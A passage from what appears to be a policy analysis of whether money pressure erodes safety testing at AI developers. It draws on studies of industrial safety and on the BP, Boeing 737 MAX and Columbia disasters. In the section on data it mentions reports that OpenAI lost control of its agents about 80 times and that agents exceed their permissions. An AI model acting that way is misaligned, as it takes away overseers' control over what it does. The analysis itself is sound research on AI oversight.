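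In 2026, when OpenAI was turning away some new subscribers, AI developers looked more like mines in a boom than failing airlines. High demand makes delaying a model more expensive, but also makes testing easier to afford. These effects could cancel out, so a comparison of rich and poor quarters might find no difference in testing even if money strongly influenced it.

### Choosing a harm to count

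Some measures of safety, such as product recalls, depend on what companies choose to reveal. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt, or closer to distress, were more likely to have a recall, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To get better evidence of causation, they studied two shocks that reduced cash flow across whole industries. They also found more recalls at companies with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis, the same kind of exposure that Cohn and Wardlaw used to study injuries.

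But a recall is partly a management decision. George Ball and his co-authors examined 25 years of recalls and found that new chief executives announce more of them than long-serving ones (*Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls*, 2021). Ball attributes this to newcomers being able to blame the previous boss. Debt might likewise affect both how many faulty products a company makes and how willing it is to announce a recall. A company short of cash would presumably want to delay an expensive recall. If so, the effect of debt on faults is larger than recall data indicate.

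Rose met the same problem when she studied incidents, which are hazards that end without serious harm. Incidents are far more common than accidents, at 87 per million departures compared with about three, so any link with profit should be easier to detect. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. At the largest airlines, however, higher profits went with more reports. International flights had almost no reported incidents, although their accident risk in her data was about 35% higher than that of domestic flights. Rose suspects that airlines failed to report many incidents abroad, and she notes that a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one.

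Measuring safety by counting broken rules can even reverse the result. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. The sample was small, but the difference may be real, because a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. Watchdogs that track AI companies mostly count breaches of published policies, and those counts may not rise and fall with actual danger.

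### What an equivalent dataset for AI would need

An AI version of these studies would need the same information from every developer for every quarter. Some of this information exists, but regulators or the companies themselves hold much of what exists.

| Data | Purpose | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Incident counts | The harm to explain | Reports to California, which will publish only combined figures |
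| Amount of use, such as hours worked by AI agents | Turns counts into rates, as departures do for airlines | Scattered company figures with no common unit |
| Testing hours for each release | Shows a cut before any harm occurs | Access times for some outside testers, mostly with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |
| Safety budgets, including computing power | Shows whether the developer cut anything | No published series |
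| Cash, debts falling due and revenue targets | Measures the pressure | Regular accounts for listed companies, mainly leaks for OpenAI |
| Release dates | Allows a count of uneventful launches | GovAI's list of 375 releases by four companies |

The lack of data on safety budgets is the largest gap in the public evidence, and it also exists in other industries. Cohn and Wardlaw report that companies generally don't track what they spend on workplace safety. Researchers could study those industries without budget data because there were many injuries to count. This approach is harder to apply to AI developers, which have disclosed few serious incidents.

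A rough calculation shows how many they would need. Suppose that incidents occur at random and are 10% more common in quarters when money is tight. With equal amounts of use in tight and comfortable quarters, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires

2 × (2.8 ÷ ln 1.1)² ≈ 1,700 incidents in each group

The roughly 80 occasions on which OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents fall far short of that. Researchers would have to count smaller failures, such as an agent exceeding its permissions. Every developer would also have to define and report these failures in the same way, because otherwise the developer that reported them most honestly would look the most dangerous.

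Even with good counts, six developers observed for five years provide only 120 quarterly records, so the choice of shock would matter a lot. The government's blacklisting of Anthropic is a poor candidate because it arose from the company's own safety restrictions. A jump in the price of rented chips would hurt developers on short contracts more than those on long ones, much as the credit crisis hurt companies whose loans were due. However, developers often rent at short notice because demand has outgrown their plans, and such rapid growth may itself create risks.

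The oil-price test suggests a slump in advertising as a better candidate, because it would reduce the money available to Google and Meta without making their AI models any more or less dangerous. If both then shortened their safety tests while Anthropic and OpenAI did not, money would be a plausible cause. However, two affected companies would be a very small sample, and OpenAI would be a less suitable comparison if its own advertising business had grown large by then.

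## Public warning signs before disasters in other industries

Statistics can show how money affects safety on average, but explaining a single disaster usually takes investigators with access to internal documents. Investigators had that access after disasters at BP, Boeing and NASA, and their findings help distinguish what outsiders could have known beforehand from what came out only afterward.

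### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The timeline comes mainly from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

| Date | Public before the explosion | Emerged only afterwards |
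|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's owner, and cut thousands of American jobs | BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, and Texas City came close |
| 2002 | Little | An internal study counted more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years and warned of a major accident |
| 2003 | The British safety regulator criticised the emphasis on short-term costs at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland | Auditors found budgets too small to deal with known risks |
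| 2004 | Three workers died in accidents at Texas City | The site completed only a third of the fixes that its process-safety investigations had called for |
| Early 2005 | Little | A staff survey found an "exceptional degree of fear" of catastrophe; a plan dated 15 March warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months |

One public document came close to the truth. In 2004 three BP engineers, including the manager of process safety at Texas City, published an article about the accidents at Grangemouth. They wrote that safety there had been "unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions". An outsider who read it had good reason to ask about BP's other refineries.

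Other evidence was falsely reassuring. Texas City's injury rate was a third of the industry average, but such rates mostly count slips and falls, which reveal little about the risk of an explosion. Injury figures also misled BP's executives, who considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because injuries were falling.

The refinery also made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other in BP. Looking for a cash shortage would have missed the financial pressure, which came from budgets set in London. Late in 2004, BP's refining executives asked for a 25% cut in capital spending, and the refinery's head won back less than half of it. Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, which seemed to support the executives, but years of neglect had left it with more to repair, and unplanned breakdowns accounted for much of the recent spending.

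At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. The panel (2007) interviewed managers and staff at all five of BP's American refineries but couldn't determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to cut costs. It didn't have the refineries' detailed budget requests, BP's budgets had no separate category for safety, and most of the plant managers from 2000 to 2004 were no longer in those jobs. Outsiders who study AI companies have far less evidence than the panel had.

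The vent stack provides the clearest link between money and the deaths. The Chemical Safety Board found that budget pressure influenced several decisions not to replace it. Merritt (2007), who chaired the board, told Congress that a flare system would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes, one flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air and the other by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 respectively, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The main source on Boeing's decisions is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

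| Date | Public at the time | Emerged only after the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | Airbus launched the A320neo, with more efficient engines, and Boeing responded with the MAX | Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed simulator training |
| 2012–2014 | Boeing announced that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course | A Boeing test pilot took 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" |
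| 2016–2017 | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane | Boeing changed MCAS without reassessing what would happen if it failed |
| Mid-2018 | Unfinished planes piled up outside Boeing's factory | A factory manager urged Boeing to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes |
| Between the crashes | Pilots and the press learned that MCAS existed | The FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime |

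Before the first crash, outsiders could see that Boeing was in a race and wanted to keep training cheap. They couldn't connect either fact to MCAS, because Boeing had removed references to the system from the pilots' training manual. After the crash, Lion Air's safety record was another possible explanation. The airline had already had ten accidents, which had killed 25 people, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016.

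Boeing's internal messages were more explicit about money. In December 2017, its chief technical pilot for the 737, who had been talking airlines out of simulator training, told a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". The message links avoiding safety training to saving money, but it doesn't show that he knew the MCAS flight-control system was dangerous, and a jury later acquitted him of defrauding airlines.

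Rivalry and money are almost impossible to separate in Boeing's case. Cheap pilot training mattered because it helped Boeing sell planes against Airbus, and The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes* reports that lawmakers attributed the failures to Boeing's desire to compete. Boeing was not short of cash, since it made a profit of more than $10 billion in 2018.

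### NASA's space shuttle Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. About a minute after launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing through the damaged area during re-entry. An independent board published its findings that August.

| Date | Public before the accident | Emerged only afterwards |
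|---|---|---|
| 1993–2002 | The shuttle's budget fell by about 40% after inflation, and its workforce shrank from about 30,000 to 17,500 | How the cuts had weakened NASA's own safety staff |
| 2000–2002 | An independent team warned about staff cuts; the head of NASA's outside safety panel told Congress he had never been so worried about the shuttle | NASA managers received a screensaver counting down to a space station deadline in February 2004 |
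| October 2002 | Foam fell off during another launch | Managers approved the next launch without resolving the problem |
| January 2003 | NASA described the foam strike on Columbia as no threat to the crew | Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing, and managers had dropped the requests |

Outsiders had more warning about NASA than about BP or Boeing, because a government agency publishes its budget and its advisers testify to Congress. But the public warnings were about staffing and ageing equipment, and gave no particular reason to fear for Columbia's flight.

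The space station was far over budget, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could finish the core of the station on time. This resembles a company's need to keep investors' confidence, although NASA had no shareholders or profits to protect. Pressure over money and deadlines is therefore not proof of greed, because it can exist without a profit motive.

### Comparison with the signs at AI companies

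Public statements about cost or speed preceded all three disasters. BP announced job cuts, Boeing promised cheap training, and NASA committed to a demanding launch schedule. OpenAI's "code red" and Sergey Brin's call for faster work at Google are similar, though both became public through leaks.

Reorganisation mattered most at BP. After merging with Amoco, BP broke up Amoco's central process-safety group and gave much of its work to individual refineries. The Baker panel concluded that this left BP with "a number of weak process safety voices". Critics fear the same result when an AI company disperses a safety team. The Texas City refinery also had nine plant managers between 1997 and the panel's report.

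Pilots had no reason to look for a chapter on software they had never heard of, so the missing information was harder to notice than a late system card would be. An AI company's omission of a dangerous test result would be similarly hard to notice.

Staff departures gave outsiders little warning about Boeing. The factory manager who had wanted to stop the production line retired in August 2018, but he didn't testify publicly until December 2019, after both crashes. Safety staff at AI companies have spoken out much sooner, which helps outsiders, although the disasters they warn about may never happen.

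### Similar pressure without a disaster

BP challenged all five of its American refineries to cut their budgets by 25% for 2005, and only Texas City had an explosion on this scale. This comparison is a weak test of the cuts' effect, because they had little time to damage equipment before the explosion in March. But the refineries also shared deeper problems, and the Baker panel found that all five tolerated serious departures from safe practice.

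Even a confidential staff survey would not have singled out Texas City. In the panel's survey, conducted after the explosion, 43% of operators there disagreed that they could challenge managers over process safety without fear, compared with 14% at Cherry Point, in Washington State, and 52% at Toledo, in Ohio. Texas City also ranked 79th of 82 American refineries for the share of time its equipment was fit to run, but none of the three refineries ranked below it had a comparable disaster in the following years.

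Airbus faced similar competitive pressure to Boeing and also put larger engines on an old design, but the A320neo had no similar pair of crashes. One reason is that Airbus had an easier engineering problem, because the A320 sits higher off the ground and had more room for the engines. Boeing had to mount the 737 MAX's engines further forward, which changed how the plane handled and led Boeing to add MCAS.

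At NASA, 87 shuttle flights landed safely between the loss of Challenger in 1986 and the loss of Columbia, many while the budget was falling. The foam that fatally damaged Columbia came off a part of the tank that had shed foam on at least six earlier flights, and all of those crews survived.

A warning sign can precede most disasters and still predict them poorly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plants have a disaster in a year. Nine of those 10 had made deep cost cuts, but so had 30% of the other 990.

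| | Disaster | No disaster | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep cost cuts | 9 | 297 | 2.9% |
| No deep cuts | 1 | 693 | 0.1% |

Cost cuts precede 90% of disasters, but only 3% of plants with cost cuts have a disaster, so an investigator who studies only the disasters can overestimate how well cost cuts predict them.

Evidence far too weak to support an accusation can still justify an inspection. A plant with cuts is about 20 times more likely to have a disaster than one without, and the Texas City explosion caused losses of more than $1.5 billion. Inspecting all 306 plants with cuts at $1 million each would cost less than a single disaster of that size.

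Deep cuts would be a much less useful warning sign if they were as common as heavy losses are among independent AI developers. If 80% of the safe plants had also made deep cuts, a plant with cuts would have a 1.1% chance of disaster, barely above the average of 1%.

### Whether investigators find what they expect

Sceptics can argue that investigators find cost pressure because they look for it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board modelled its Texas City inquiry on the Columbia board's, which had looked beyond the technical fault to NASA's culture and budget. Every large organisation has tight budgets and frustrated engineers, so investigators who examine culture and budget will nearly always find signs of cost pressure.

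BP made a version of this objection when the board publicly blamed budget cuts in October 2006. A BP spokesman said the company didn't understand the basis for some of the board's comments, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* reports that BP's own inquiry had not listed funding among the root causes. But BP had an obvious interest in that conclusion because lawsuits were pending.

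The best reply to concerns about hindsight comes from documents written before anyone knew there would be a disaster. An executive had asked how the refinery got into such poor condition, and in October 2002 analysts working for BP found that its condition was "clearly linked" to a decade of lower maintenance spending. The explosion came 29 months later, so hindsight can't have influenced them. Boeing's message about savings also predates both crashes, and NASA's engineers asked for pictures while Columbia was still in orbit.

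Even old documents can be quoted selectively. The House committee received about 600,000 pages, and a search of that many pages from any manufacturer would probably turn up an employee boasting about savings. This is less of a problem for the BP analysis because it examined ten years of spending at the whole site.

A fairer test would apply the same scrutiny to organisations that had no disaster. The Baker panel came closest by examining all five refineries, and it thought BP had underinvested in at least some of the others too. This makes it less likely that investigators imagined the cost pressure at Texas City after the explosion, but also less likely that cost pressure alone explains why Texas City exploded and the others didn't.
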